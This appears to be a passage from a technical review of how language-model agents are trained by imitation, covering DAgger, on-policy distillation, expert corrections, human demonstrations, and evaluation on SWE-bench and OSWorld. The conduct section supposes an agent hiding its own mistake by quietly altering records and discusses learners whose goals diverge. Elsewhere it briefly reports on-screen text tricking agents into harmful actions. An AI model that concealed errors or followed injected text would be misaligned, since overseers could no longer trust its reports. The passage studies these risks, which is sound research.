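Sinha and colleagues directly tested the premise that errors are independent. They gave models a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure comes from mistakes in carrying out the steps.

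Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of making no mistakes by turn 15. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have stayed above 50% until turn 69, so accuracy per turn was falling as the task went on.

Accuracy could have fallen because the history was getting longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further with each increase in the share of wrong answers. They call this effect of past errors self-conditioning. A model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to continue a history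 full of errors with another error.

Models with more than 200 billion parameters had almost no trouble with long histories that were free of errors, but they still did worse when the history contained errors. In these models, each error makes the next more likely, as in Kääriäinen's sequence, so success falls faster than LeCun's formula predicts.

Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. At turn 100, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after one with no errors. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. Or earlier turns may not have affected the models' answers, because the software removed the reasoning from those turns and the new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Cutting the history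 also helped models without reasoning, which supports the second explanation. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

Reasoning also let models take many more steps in a single turn. When asked to add a long list of words with at least 80% accuracy, DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six steps without reasoning, while GPT-5 managed 2,176 with it. Under LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps.

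The adding task is a limited model of an agent's work. A run counts as failed after one wrong total, even if the model later corrects it. The difficulty of each step also matters. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, models that only had to add 1 to a written counter at each step kept it accurate. But Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including the simulated store WebShop.

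LeCun's premises therefore don't hold. Models can undo many errors, which makes long tasks easier than the formula implies, but some models make more errors after seeing their own, which makes long tasks harder. How a model handles its own mistakes depends partly on its training, and agents trained on an expert's trajectories have seen few of their own mistakes during training.

### Drift from the expert, turn by turn

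Lauffer and colleagues measured how far cloned agents move away from their expert. The expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the learners were a 7-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on its bug-fixing runs. Each model made 50 attempts at each of ten problems. After every turn, Lauffer and colleagues converted the whole history so far into a list of 4,096 numbers, using an embedding model that gives similar texts similar lists.

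They then compared groups of ten learner histories with groups of ten expert histories from the same turn. Each group has an average $\mu$ and a spread $\Sigma$, and the Fréchet distance between the learner's group $L$ and the expert's group $E$ is

$$\|\mu_L-\mu_E\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_L+\Sigma_E-2(\Sigma_L\Sigma_E)^{1/2}\big).$$

The distance is zero when the two groups have the same average and spread. For both learners, it fell slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising steadily. Different groups of the expert's runs stayed close to one another throughout.

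This is direct evidence of covariate shift in language-model agents, but it doesn't show how much harm the shift does. A learner that finds the bug by a different route is far from the expert by this measure, even if its route is just as good. A history also keeps everything written earlier, so a difference at turn 12 remains at turn 40. The later turns may also come mostly from difficult runs, since an agent that solves a problem quickly stops early. Finding out whether the shift matters requires training on the states it leads to and checking whether the agent improves.

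### Handing over to the expert in mid-task

Lauffer and colleagues do this with a method they call on-policy expert corrections. The learner starts the task, and after a random number of turns between 0 and 30, the expert takes over and works until the end. The software rewrites the history into the expert's usual format but doesn't reveal that another model wrote the earlier turns. In one run, the learner spent 29 turns looking for a bug without finding it. The expert then found the bug and wrote, tested and submitted a fix.

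If the expert finishes the run, instead of supplying single actions as in DAgger, researchers can check the result with unit tests and discard runs that fail. But this method loses DAgger's guarantee, because the learner trains only on the expert's turns, and only the first of these starts from a state the learner reached by itself.

The 32-billion-parameter learner had already cloned 2,000 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs. The table shows how further training affected its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub.

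| Further training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 cloned runs | 36.0% |
| 961 cloned and 961 corrected runs | 39.0% |
| 2,000 cloned and 961 corrected runs | 40.0% |
| Best mix, also training on the learner's own turns | 31.8% |
| Best mix, keeping repetitive runs | 36.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the agent trained on 3,000 cloned runs and the one trained on the mix of 2,961, because the amounts of data are almost equal. The mix replaced a third of the cloned runs with corrected ones, and the agent trained on it solved 20 more problems. The gain is useful but not much larger than the uncertainty of such tests. When Lauffer and colleagues re-tested an earlier 32-billion-parameter agent, they measured 36.4%, while its makers had reported 40.2%, so differences in the test setup can evidently matter as much as the corrections did.

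Training on the learner's own turns as well as the expert's eliminated almost all of the gain, even though every run had ended in a working fix. Runs in which the expert rescues the learner still contain the mistakes that made the rescue necessary, so the learner's turns belong in the history but not in the loss. Training on runs made entirely by the learner was also harmful at this size, even with the failed runs removed.

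Even a few repetitive runs can harm training, although they end in success. Some agents read a file in small pieces over dozens of turns, or issued the same command again and again, and still solved an easy problem. The researchers removed runs with three identical commands in a row or at least 20 file-reading commands in a row. At the larger size, this removed only 45 runs, about 4% of the total, but keeping them lowered performance by 3.6 points. Lauffer and colleagues explain that a long series of nearly identical actions has an outsized influence on training. On a smaller benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter learner solved 13.3% of problems before further training, 11% after training that included such runs, and 17% after training with them filtered out.

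If drift is the problem, corrections from later in a run should help more, because the learner has had more time to drift. Lauffer and colleagues tested this with three equal-sized sets of corrected runs, each mixed with the same number of cloned runs. The scores were 31.0% when the expert took over within the first 7 turns, 32.4% for turns 7 to 15 and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. The order fits the theory, but the highest and lowest scores differ by only eight problems.

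The corrections also did not clearly teach the agent to escape loops. GPT-5 classified the failed runs and attributed 50% of those that ended without a submitted fix to loops after cloning, compared with 54% after the best mix.

### DAgger with a language model as the expert

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original DAgger. It applies shared control turn by turn, and the expert labels each state with a whole turn of reasoning and commands. The labels therefore cover the states in which the learner is still making its mistakes, whereas Lauffer and colleagues' method leaves those states out.

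In a second version, the learner acts for a number of turns and the expert then finishes, with the learner's part growing over time. Li and colleagues name this version after AggreVaTe because of the handover, but its labels are still the expert's actions rather than the costs of mistakes that AggreVaTe uses.

The learners were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the expert was a 30-billion-parameter coding model from the same family. All methods started from the same learner. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on 100 tasks held out from training and on 466 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems.

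| Training | 4B, kept back | 4B, Verified | 8B, kept back | 8B, Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 8.0 | 11.6 | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| Cloning successful expert runs | 15.0 | 22.9 | 12.0 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 16.0 | 23.4 | 16.0 | 26.2 |
| Learner first, expert finishes | 16.0 | 24.5 | 17.0 | 27.3 |
| DAgger-style mixing | 17.0 | 27.3 | 19.0 | 29.8 |

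DAgger-style training did best with both learner sizes and on both tests. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved about 20 more problems than cloning with the smaller learner and 30 more with the larger one. The differences on the 100 other tasks are too small to mean much by themselves.

Cloning still accounts for most of the improvement. DAgger-style training gained 16.1 points over the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, and cloning supplied 11.7 of them. For the larger model, cloning supplied 15.7 of 22.1 points. Among other things, cloning taught the models to finish. The smaller model submitted a fix on 52% of problems before training and on 98% after cloning.

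GRPO, which has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces the better attempts, had only 293 training tasks, while the other methods had 2,338. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence about how reinforcement learning would do with as many tasks. The cloning baseline is a fairer comparison, but it differs from DAgger in more than the states it trains on. It used only expert runs that passed the tests, while the DAgger-style loss includes every state the agents visited. Filtering on success can remove hard tasks and recoveries, so some of DAgger's advantage may come from keeping them.

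Li and colleagues also measured the disagreement between learner and expert in the states the learner reached on its own, which is close to the $\varepsilon'$ in the guarantee for DAgger. Unlike the distance between histories, this measure doesn't penalize the learner for taking a different route to the bug, because both models respond to the same history. They let the 4-billion-parameter learner attempt 100 tasks and averaged, over its tokens, the logarithm of the ratio of the learner's probability to the expert's. With cloning, the disagreement fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training, then rose to 0.126 as training on the expert's runs continued. With DAgger-style training, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there.

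The scores showed a similar pattern. On a 100-problem subset of SWE-bench Verified, cloning peaked at 20% and slipped to 19% with more data, while DAgger-style training rose from 20% to 26%. The drop amounts to one problem, which is too small to show that more cloning did harm, but extra expert runs had clearly stopped helping, as extra laps had in the racing game.

### How on-policy distillation works

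DAgger needs the expert to write out its own action. In on-policy distillation, the expert only has to read. Training repeats four steps:

1. The learner attempts a task by itself, choosing every token.
2. The expert model processes the learner's text and reports the probability it would have given to each token the learner wrote.
3. Each token receives a score, the logarithm of the expert's probability divided by the learner's.
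4. Training makes tokens with high scores more likely and tokens with low scores less likely. The learner then makes new attempts.

Suppose the learner opens a file, an action it gave a probability of 0.6 and the expert would have given 0.1. The score is $\ln(0.1/0.6)$, or −1.8, so training discourages the choice. If the learner runs a test that it gave 0.2 and the expert would have given 0.5, the score is +0.9. A run of several thousand tokens produces several thousand scores, whereas reinforcement learning for agents usually provides a single success or failure per run.

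In a given state, the average score with its sign reversed is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_E(a\mid s)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the learner and $\pi_E$ the expert. The sum gives weight to actions in proportion to how often the *learner* takes them, while the cloning loss weights them by how often the expert does. This matters when the learner can't do everything the expert can. Suppose the expert uses two repairs equally often and the learner can carry out only one. A learner that always uses that one has a divergence of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Its cloning loss would be infinite, because it gives no probability to half of the expert's actions. Cloning therefore pushes it to attempt a repair it can't complete, and distillation lets it settle on the one it can.

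The drawback of distillation is that the learner gets scores only for what it tries. If it never tries running the tests, no score will make it more likely to do so. A weak learner may also be too far off course to recover by the fifth turn, and the expert then spends the rest of the run scoring text that follows from those early mistakes. Li and colleagues give this as the reason for distillation's slow start in their experiment. After about 3,000 training samples, it had reached 13% on the 100-problem subset, while both methods in which the expert took some of the turns had reached 20%. Distillation also needs the expert's probabilities, which the owners of closed models generally don't provide, whereas DAgger needs only the expert's text.

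Distillation might beat cloning when the learner can't represent its expert, but that can't be the only reason it does better. Sriraman and colleagues point out that distillation also wins when the expert has the same architecture as the learner and differs only in having had additional reinforcement learning. They attribute this to errors in the expert's behavior, which do more damage when the learner has only recordings of that behavior.

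### Whose states and whose actions

Li and colleagues write all these methods in one form. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_s,\;a\sim p_a}\big[\,w(s,a)\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big],$$

where $p_s$ determines the states, $p_a$ determines the actions the learner trains on, and $w$ is the weight each action gets. The table adds Lauffer and colleagues' method and rejection sampling to theirs.

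| Method | Whose states | Whose actions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Expert's | Expert's | Equal |
| On-policy expert corrections | Learner's up to the handover, then increasingly the expert's | Expert's | Equal, if the run passes the tests |
| DAgger | A mixture, with more of the learner's over time | Expert's | Equal |
| On-policy distillation | Learner's | Learner's | Expert's probability relative to the learner's |
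| Rejection sampling on the learner's runs | Learner's | Learner's | Equal, if the run succeeds |
| Reinforcement learning | Learner's | Learner's | How much better the action turned out than average |

Covariate shift depends on whether the training states come from the expert or the learner. The source of the actions limits what the learner can discover. If it trains on its own actions, it can find solutions the expert doesn't know, but it can't learn a skill it never happens to try.

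Zhang and colleagues, whose agent writes programs to test hardware designs, tried these options in order. The 4-billion-parameter learner started at a pass rate of 28.4%. Cloning its 30-billion-parameter expert raised this to 60.2%, training on the expert's repairs of the learner's drafts raised it to 67.0%, and training on the learner's repairs of its own drafts raised it to 69.2%. Each stage also added data, so these gains don't isolate the effect of the states the learner trained on. A separate comparison isolated it by keeping the numbers of simulator runs and training examples equal, and the learner improved more from expert repairs of its own drafts than from expert repairs of the expert's drafts.

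By the last stage, the learner's own repairs were about as useful for training as the expert's, because the researchers could use the simulator's scores to keep only the best ones.

Zhang and colleagues got better results from training on the stages one after another than from training once on all the data together, which goes against DAgger's practice of pooling data from all rounds. They think that repairs of an early, weak model's drafts dilute the more relevant lessons from later drafts. Pooling prevents swings between opposite mistakes, but these may be less of a danger when each stage starts from a model that already works fairly well.

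### Cloning corrections that someone else needed

When agents lack examples of recovery, recording some and cloning them does not always fix the problem. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned models on transcripts in which a wrong answer is followed by a corrected one. The models often failed to correct themselves on new problems.

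Kumar and colleagues found two reasons why training on correction transcripts can fail to teach a model to correct its own mistakes. First, the transcripts contained the mistakes of the model that produced them, and the trained model made different ones. This is covariate shift again, since the trained model had seen how to recover only from states it rarely reached. Second, training could settle on a single style of correction that seldom helped, such as leaving the first answer almost unchanged. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts worked better.

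Later experiments support the explanation that the mistakes need to be the learner's own. Lauffer and colleagues also had the learner clone transcripts of a mistake followed by a recovery. These corrected runs helped, and the mistakes in them came from the learner. Zhang and colleagues' comparison is a more direct test because it varied only whose drafts the expert repaired.

In the math experiments of Ye and colleagues, models learned from mistakes that a program had inserted. These mistakes were all of one kind, which the models were also prone to make themselves. Artificial mistakes may therefore be good enough when we know in advance which mistakes the learner will make, a condition that DART also relies on.

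### From small coding agents to frontier models

Researchers can use experiments with small models to answer questions that METR's time horizons can't, because they know exactly what each agent trained on and can change one part of it. They have shown that cloned agents reach states their experts don't, and that the agents learn more from expert answers in those states than from the same amount of further cloning. Both findings come from more than one group. It is less clear whether the effect would be about as large in a model a hundred times larger.

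In Lauffer and colleagues' experiments, training on the learner's own turns made no difference with a 7-billion-parameter model but canceled nearly all the benefit with a 32-billion-parameter one. Repetitive runs, however, were more than twice as common with the smaller model. Since one problem was worse in the larger model and the other in the smaller, these two sizes don't show a trend that can be extended to frontier models. Size also doesn't reliably predict performance across generations of models. Li and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter agent solved 29.8% of the SWE-bench problems, while an older 32-billion-parameter agent trained on the same collection of tasks had solved 20.6%.

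The effects could be smaller or larger in frontier models. A large learner can represent its expert more closely, which brings it nearer to the conditions under which Foster and colleagues prove that cloning is enough. In the adding task, scale also removed most of the harm from long histories, but it did not remove self-conditioning. Longer tasks also give an agent more time to drift.

Software repair is also an unusually forgiving test. An agent can undo an edit to a file, so the recoverability $u$ is small for most mistakes, and DAgger's guarantee is strongest when $u$ is small. Researchers can easily identify successful runs with unit tests and restart the task as often as they like. An agent that sends messages or moves money can make mistakes that no later action can repair, and often no program can score its work.

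Every learner in these experiments had a more capable model to learn from. A company training the most capable model has no stronger model to supply corrections. The company can use reinforcement learning when a program can check the results, but otherwise it has to ask people, who are slower than a model and can't report the probability they would have given each token.

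## Curated human demonstrations for language-model agents

Human experts work more slowly than language models and rarely write down their reasoning as they work. But they know things about their jobs that no model has learned, and a company may want its agent to copy their conduct as well as their skill.

### What recordings leave out

Recordings of a person's screen, clicks and typing show what the person did but not why, as *CUA-Suite* (2026), a collection of such recordings, points out. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that this missing reasoning matters when training agents on about 27,000 recordings of people using desktop computers. An agent trained only on screenshots and actions completed 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 real computer tasks. An agent trained on about the same number of recordings, with written reasoning added before each action and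 some other changes to the training, completed 18.5%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, not the people in the recordings, wrote that reasoning afterwards, based on the task, the screenshots and the action the person had taken. In a test with 17,000 recordings, a short thought before each action gave 11.5%, while longer reasoning that also checked earlier steps for mistakes gave 15.3%.

Adding reasoning to demonstrations can also lower an agent's success rate. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on explanations of expert actions that were written without information about where other actions would have led. Its success rate in the simulated store WebShop was 25.0%, compared with 47.3% for plain cloning. They suggest that the explanations contained invented facts. In OpenCUA, by contrast, Claude compared the screens before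 and after each action and checked the reasoning against them.

Reasoning that passes such a check is still a guess. Suppose an office worker picks the second supplier because the first one was rude on the phone. A model that sees only the screen might write that the second supplier delivers faster. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a later computer-use agent trained partly on human recordings, filters out reasoning that conflicts with the screen or the action, but this explanation conflicts with neither. The learner would then copy both a choice based on information it can't see and a false reason for that choice.

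Recordings can also reveal too much. In a screenshot taken at the instant of a click, the pointer is already on the right button, so a learner can predict the click without understanding the task. Wang and colleagues remove this shortcut, which is like the brake light on the dashboard, by using the last distinct screen before the pointer started moving.

A person also supplies one action without the probabilities that on-policy distillation requires. If someone opens a menu, we can't tell whether a keyboard shortcut would have been just as good. Treating all other actions as mistakes is risky. When Zhang and colleagues trained models to prefer the expert's action to the learner's alternatives, training collapsed within tens of updates, although the best version before the collapse beat plain cloning.

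### What one correction costs

A person who corrects an agent in the middle of a task first has to find out what it has done. Suppose a software task takes 80 turns and each turn adds 400 words of reasoning, commands and output. Suppose also that the person reads 240 words a minute and needs one minute to decide on an action and write it down. The resulting history of 32,000 words is realistic, since runs in *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of software and research tasks, average 42,400 tokens, which is about the same length.

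| What the person does | Reading (minutes) | Acting (minutes) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the whole task | – | 80 | 80 |
| Corrects one action, at turn 40 | 67 | 1 | 68 |
| Takes over after turn 30 and finishes | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Corrects all 80 turns in order | 133 | 80 | 213 |
| Shares the 80 corrections with 79 others, one turn each | 5,400 | 80 | 5,480 |

A single correction takes almost as long as demonstrating the whole task, which would produce 80 labeled actions. In the last row, reading time grows with the square of the task's length because each person has to read the history from the beginning. Reading only a quarter of the words cuts the time to correct turn 40 to about 18 minutes, but the reader may miss the error that caused the trouble.

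The estimate also affects the comparison by Li and Zhang, which favors interactive labels when each costs well under $R/u$ times as much as a recorded one. For a task that only succeeds or fails, $R = 1$. If interactive labels cost 68 times as much, the comparison favors them only when $u$, the most that a single wrong action can lower the chance of success, is well below 1.5 percentage points. If one person corrects the whole run, each label costs only 2.7 times as much as a recorded one.

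Written reasoning that helps train an agent can also slow down the person supervising it. The synthetic notes in *CUA-Suite* average 497 words per step, so 80 steps would take 2 hours and 45 minutes to read. Giving the agent a shorter state would reduce this reading. Zhang and colleagues' agent for writing hardware tests receives only its current program and the latest simulator feedback. With a 30-billion-parameter model, this gave a pass rate of 63.9%, compared with 59.5% when the agent kept the whole history. A person could correct such an agent without reading its earlier attempts, but only when the current files contain everything that matters, which isn't true of a negotiation by email.

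### How much the people contributed

Agents trained on small sets of human demonstrations have improved a lot, but only part of that improvement came from people. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) shows this unusually clearly. Two people recorded 312 tasks on Windows computers in one day, spending about three minutes on each. They could discard a run they were unhappy with or rewrite the task description to match what they had done. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote the missing reasoning and proposed nine alternative actions for each step, which were added as training examples for the same screen without being executed.

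The table shows how versions of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that reads images and text, did on 141 Windows tasks.

| Training data | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 14.9% |
| 312 human runs with reasoning written by Claude | 17.2% |
| 3,120 runs by Claude | 26.2% |
| 312 human runs and 2,808 runs by Claude | 26.9% |
| 312 human runs with nine Claude actions added at each step | 36.0% |

Claude scored 32.6%. Training on the human actions alone let the learner complete only about three more tasks, but the human runs were useful as a source of states. The learner improved more from Claude's suggestions in states a competent person had reached than from Claude's own complete runs. He and colleagues explain that Claude's mistakes accumulate when it works alone. Another likely reason is that they used all 3,120 of Claude's runs, apparently including failures, whereas the annotators had removed their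 own failed runs. Training only on Claude's successful runs would show how much of the ten-point advantage came from the human states.

The improvement also depended on what the base model already knew. He et al. examined 50 tasks that only the trained model completed. Most of the gains came from better planning, such as checking results and correcting mistakes. They found no clear gain in knowledge of the software or clicking accuracy. The same data raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score only from 5.0% to 6.4%.

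LIMI has an even smaller dataset of 78 demonstrations. GPT-5 took the actions while four PhD students guided it, and they repeated each task until it succeeded. Training on these demonstrations raised the score of GLM-4.5, a model with 355 billion parameters, from 45.1% to 73.5% on AgencyBench, a test of long software and research tasks. Training the same model on 10,000 runs from another dataset raised its score to only 47.8%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that careful selection matters more than quantity.

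That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. AgencyBench has only ten tasks, and one of them, building the board game Gomoku in stages up to an advanced computer opponent, closely matches the query the paper uses to illustrate its data. On seven other benchmarks, the average gain was about three points with the command-line tools used in training and about one point without them. LIMI shows that a capable model can adapt to a particular way of working from very few examples. A smaller model from the same family reached 34.3% after the training, less than the larger one scored without it.

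OpenCUA is a better test of human data at scale. More than 600 people recorded tasks over six months, producing a dataset of 22,625 tasks averaging 18.6 steps. Recording cost about $20,000, and adding synthetic reasoning brought the total to about $32,000. Reviewers graded each task on the clarity, diversity and complexity of its goal, so the grades select for useful tasks more than for skilled people. In one comparison, increasing the training set from 7,000 to 27,000 recordings raised success on OSWorld from 9.8% to 18.5%, even though most of the added recordings came from other operating systems.

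Each extra recording also came with more of Claude's reasoning, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The strongest OpenCUA model reached 45.0% on a corrected version of the benchmark, compared with 5.0% for its base model. The OpenCUA model's training also included a large amount of general data and 8,000 runs by an agent built on OpenAI's o3.

The work on early experience measures what a learner can add to demonstrations by trying other actions. In each state of an expert run, the learner tries a few alternatives and observes the results. It then trains either to predict those results or to use them to explain why the expert's action was better. Both methods beat cloning on all eight benchmarks, with three models. In WebShop, where the demonstrations came from people and models, the 8-billion-parameter learner scored 0% before training, 47.3% after cloning and about 58% with either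 method. With early experience, an eighth of the demonstrations was enough to beat cloning on the full set. But the learner starts from the expert's states and goes only one action beyond them, so it isn't taught how to recover from mistakes that have built up over many turns.

### The 2026 successors

Newer systems use human recordings as one part of a larger training process. One of them, *Qwen-CUA*, completes 86.2% of the tasks in the corrected version of OSWorld. The people who make its recordings work on computers with realistic personal files and in professional software such as Blender, and they include recoveries from errors and final checks. After each training run, the developers collect new recordings in areas where the model is weak. They also use runs by other models, and they apply reinforcement learning to about 40,000 tasks that a program can check. In the final round, reinforcement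 learning raised the score on a separate set of tasks from 0.734 to 0.770. The results don't show how much of the earlier progress came from the human recordings.

*WebChain* (Fan, Wan and colleagues, 2026) collected 31,725 human recordings on 428 real websites, including tasks that require logging in, which automated collection often can't do. Models trained on more of this data did better, but the test counted how often they matched a person's action in a recorded state, so it measured held-out error. The training is called reinforcement learning, but its reward also measures agreement with the recorded action, so it doesn't prepare the learner for pages that its own wrong clicks would open.

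Other projects base their tasks on human work but have models demonstrate them. *WorkFactory* (2026) describes 112,686 constructed tasks from 612 occupations, all demonstrated by a model. Training on them raised one agent's Elo rating on a benchmark of professional work from 879 to 1,565. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) builds long tasks from chains of related code changes that programmers submitted to real projects. Model demonstrations are much cheaper than recordings of people when models can already do the work, but they can't supply skills that the demonstrating model lacks.

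### Selecting for good conduct

A bank might record only the employees who follow its rules most carefully, hoping that an agent trained to imitate them will be just as careful. The argument is that if these employees never send customer data to a private address, a good predictor of their actions will give that action a very low probability, so nobody has to write a complete list of forbidden actions.

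The theory of cloning supports this under favorable conditions. If a deterministic expert causes harm in a fraction $p$ of runs, and the clone behaves differently in at most a fraction $x$ of runs, then the clone causes harm in at most $p + x$ of its runs. But conduct usually has to meet a stricter standard than skill. In the earlier example with 20 situations and four commands, about 310,000 demonstrations are needed for $x = 0.01\%$, compared with about 310 for $x = 10\%$. The argument also assumes that the clone's tasks come from the same source as the expert's and that the learner can represent the expert.

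The main objection to curated demonstrations is that the clone can create situations no demonstrator was ever in. A careful bookkeeper never pays an invoice twice, so the recordings don't show what an honest bookkeeper does after paying one twice. The clone may make that mistake and then have to choose between reporting it and quietly changing the books. Selecting for spotless records removes the people who would have been recorded admitting a mistake. Restraint is also hard to record. If an employee notices an open salary file and decides not to read it, the recording looks the same as if they had never noticed it. A record may also be clean only because nothing tempting came up, just as a high return may be due to luck.

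AI alignment researchers have raised related concerns. In *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano objects that a learner less capable than the person it copies may fail badly by attempting what that person would do. Imitation gives it no reason to prefer a safer plan that it could carry out. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger worries that a powerful learner may predict people by learning to plan as they do, but toward slightly different goals. Such a system could match people on ordinary tasks but act very differently when it has new options.

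Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda offer a possible answer in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). Their learner keeps several models of the person that fit the data well. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and otherwise asks the person what to do. Suppose one model assigns probability 0.9 to the person approving a payment and 0.1 to calling the customer, while another assigns 0.2 and 0.8. The learner approves with probability 0.2, calls with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.7. Cohen and colleagues prove that events sufficiently unlikely when the person acts remain unlikely when the learner acts, and that the learner asks less and less often. The proof requires one of the candidate models to be correct and the person to be available. If the person has to read a long history before each answer, the early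 questions could take a great deal of their time.

Experiments on computer-use agents provide only indirect evidence about conduct. OSWorld includes 30 impossible tasks, where the right response is to report that the task can't be done. In a study by He and colleagues, the base model did this on 26 of them and the trained model on 19. Annotators could rewrite a task to match what they had done, so the training data probably contained few examples of someone reporting failure, which may explain the drop. He and colleagues instead attribute the base model's high score to its weakness. It completed only 4.4% of the possible tasks, and a weak model that gives up easily will look honest on impossible ones. Both explanations may be partly right, and the result suggests that selecting for completed work can change how readily an agent reports failure.

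In a test of whether on-screen text can trick an agent into harmful actions, attacks succeeded 16.4% of the time against Qwen-CUA, compared with 36.6% against the earlier model Qwen3.7. But the two models differ in much more than their human data. Researchers could test selection for conduct directly by training two agents on demonstrations from equally skilled groups, only one of them chosen for its conduct, and comparing how the agents behave after making a serious mistake.

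### What to record

Builders should save the screen from before each action begins, the result of the action, and any other information the person consulted. The first recommendation follows from OpenCUA's human recordings, and the third from the theory of hidden information. It also seems sensible to ask people to explain each important decision in a sentence as they make it, since a model can only guess their reasons later. This last suggestion is an extrapolation, because the experiments above used reasoning written by models.

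People could also mark where each part of a task begins. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 4 recordings as instructions, without training it on them. On vaguely worded tasks in Google Slides, grouping the actions under labeled subgoals raised success from 76.7% to 90.7%, while plain lists of actions had no significant effect. The gain came from only six tasks, and training on such labels might work differently.

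Recordings should include long tasks and clear endings. In tests by He and colleagues, raising the limit from 30 steps to 50 lowered their agent's success from 36.0% to 31.4%, often because it kept working after finishing the task and undid the correct result. They attribute this to the training data, in which over 90% of the runs had at most 15 steps. The untrained model also got worse, from 14.9% to 11.9%, so short demonstrations can't be the only cause.

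### Which steps to train on

When a person makes a mistake and recovers, builders should keep both in the history but train only on the recovery. Wang and colleagues did this with human recordings, using Claude to flag wrong or redundant steps. They excluded those steps from the training loss, but the reasoning at later steps could still refer to the mistakes. This was part of a change that raised success from 11.5% to 15.3%, though the same change also made the reasoning more detailed in other ways. Experiments by Lauffer and colleagues give stronger evidence for leaving bad steps out of the loss, but in those experiments the expert was a model and the mistakes were the learner's own.

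Mistakes that nobody corrects can harm the learner, as the dropped objects did in Bedi's robot experiments. An office recording in which someone enters the wrong amount and moves on would probably do similar harm, so a reviewer should remove or mark such steps. People and agents also make different mistakes, so recordings of people recovering from their own mistakes can't replace examples that start from the agent's failures.

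### Where to spend expert time

Starting with ordinary demonstrations takes the least human time. Contributors to OpenCUA recorded about ten tasks an hour, or roughly 19 seconds per step. The demonstrations should cover many different tasks, because Lauffer and colleagues found that training on too many runs of the same problem hurt performance. Their experts were models, but repeated human recordings of one task would be similarly narrow.

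Once the learner can do some of the work, its failures show where people are needed. Qwen-CUA's developers collect new human recordings in weak areas, though they don't report a comparison with collecting the same number at random. The best controlled evidence comes from the hardware-testing agent, which improved most when a model repaired its worst drafts. For human correction, this suggests choosing a few serious failures and having one person work through each run. That person reads the history once and can then correct several turns or take over, which costs far less per action than sending isolated turns to different people.

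Builders can save human time for questions that nothing else can answer. The learner can find out what its own alternative actions do, and a stronger model, if available, can suggest other good actions at steps in a human recording. People are most valuable when a mistake can't be undone, when no program can check the result, or when the right action depends on professional or ethical judgment. This division of labor is an inference from the costs and experiments with models.

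### How to evaluate the agent

Matching human actions on recorded steps is a useful early check but a poor basis for choosing between agents. On 100 held-out OpenCUA tasks, reviewers listed several acceptable actions for each step. The 7-billion-parameter OpenCUA model chose an acceptable action 75.2% of the time, compared with 73.1% for OpenAI's computer-use agent. When the agents acted on their own on OSWorld, with a limit of 100 steps, OpenAI's agent completed 31.4% of tasks and the OpenCUA model 26.6%. The recorded steps came from the same collection as the OpenCUA model's training data, which probably favored it on the first test. That test did show one weakness in the OpenCUA model, which recognized the right moment to stop in 44.3% of cases, compared with 80.0% for OpenAI's agent.

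A single attempt per task isn't enough to judge an agent's reliability. One OpenCUA model succeeded in 20.1% of single attempts, but it completed 38.6% of tasks at least once in 16 attempts. Even though the model always chose its most likely output, small differences such as the date on the computer were enough to change the result. The average over repeated attempts is a better guide to reliability than the best of 16.

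The test tasks should differ clearly from the training tasks, and the comparison should include the base model, a model trained on the human data alone, and any model that added reasoning or actions. The second row of He and colleagues' table shows that the human actions alone added about two points. Without that row, a reader might have credited the 312 human demonstrations with the full 21-point improvement. To assess conduct, some tests should begin after the agent has made a mistake, and a person should judge whether it reports, repairs or hides the mistake. Research on driving and with model experts supports testing from such states, but the computer-use results above come from ordinary starting points.
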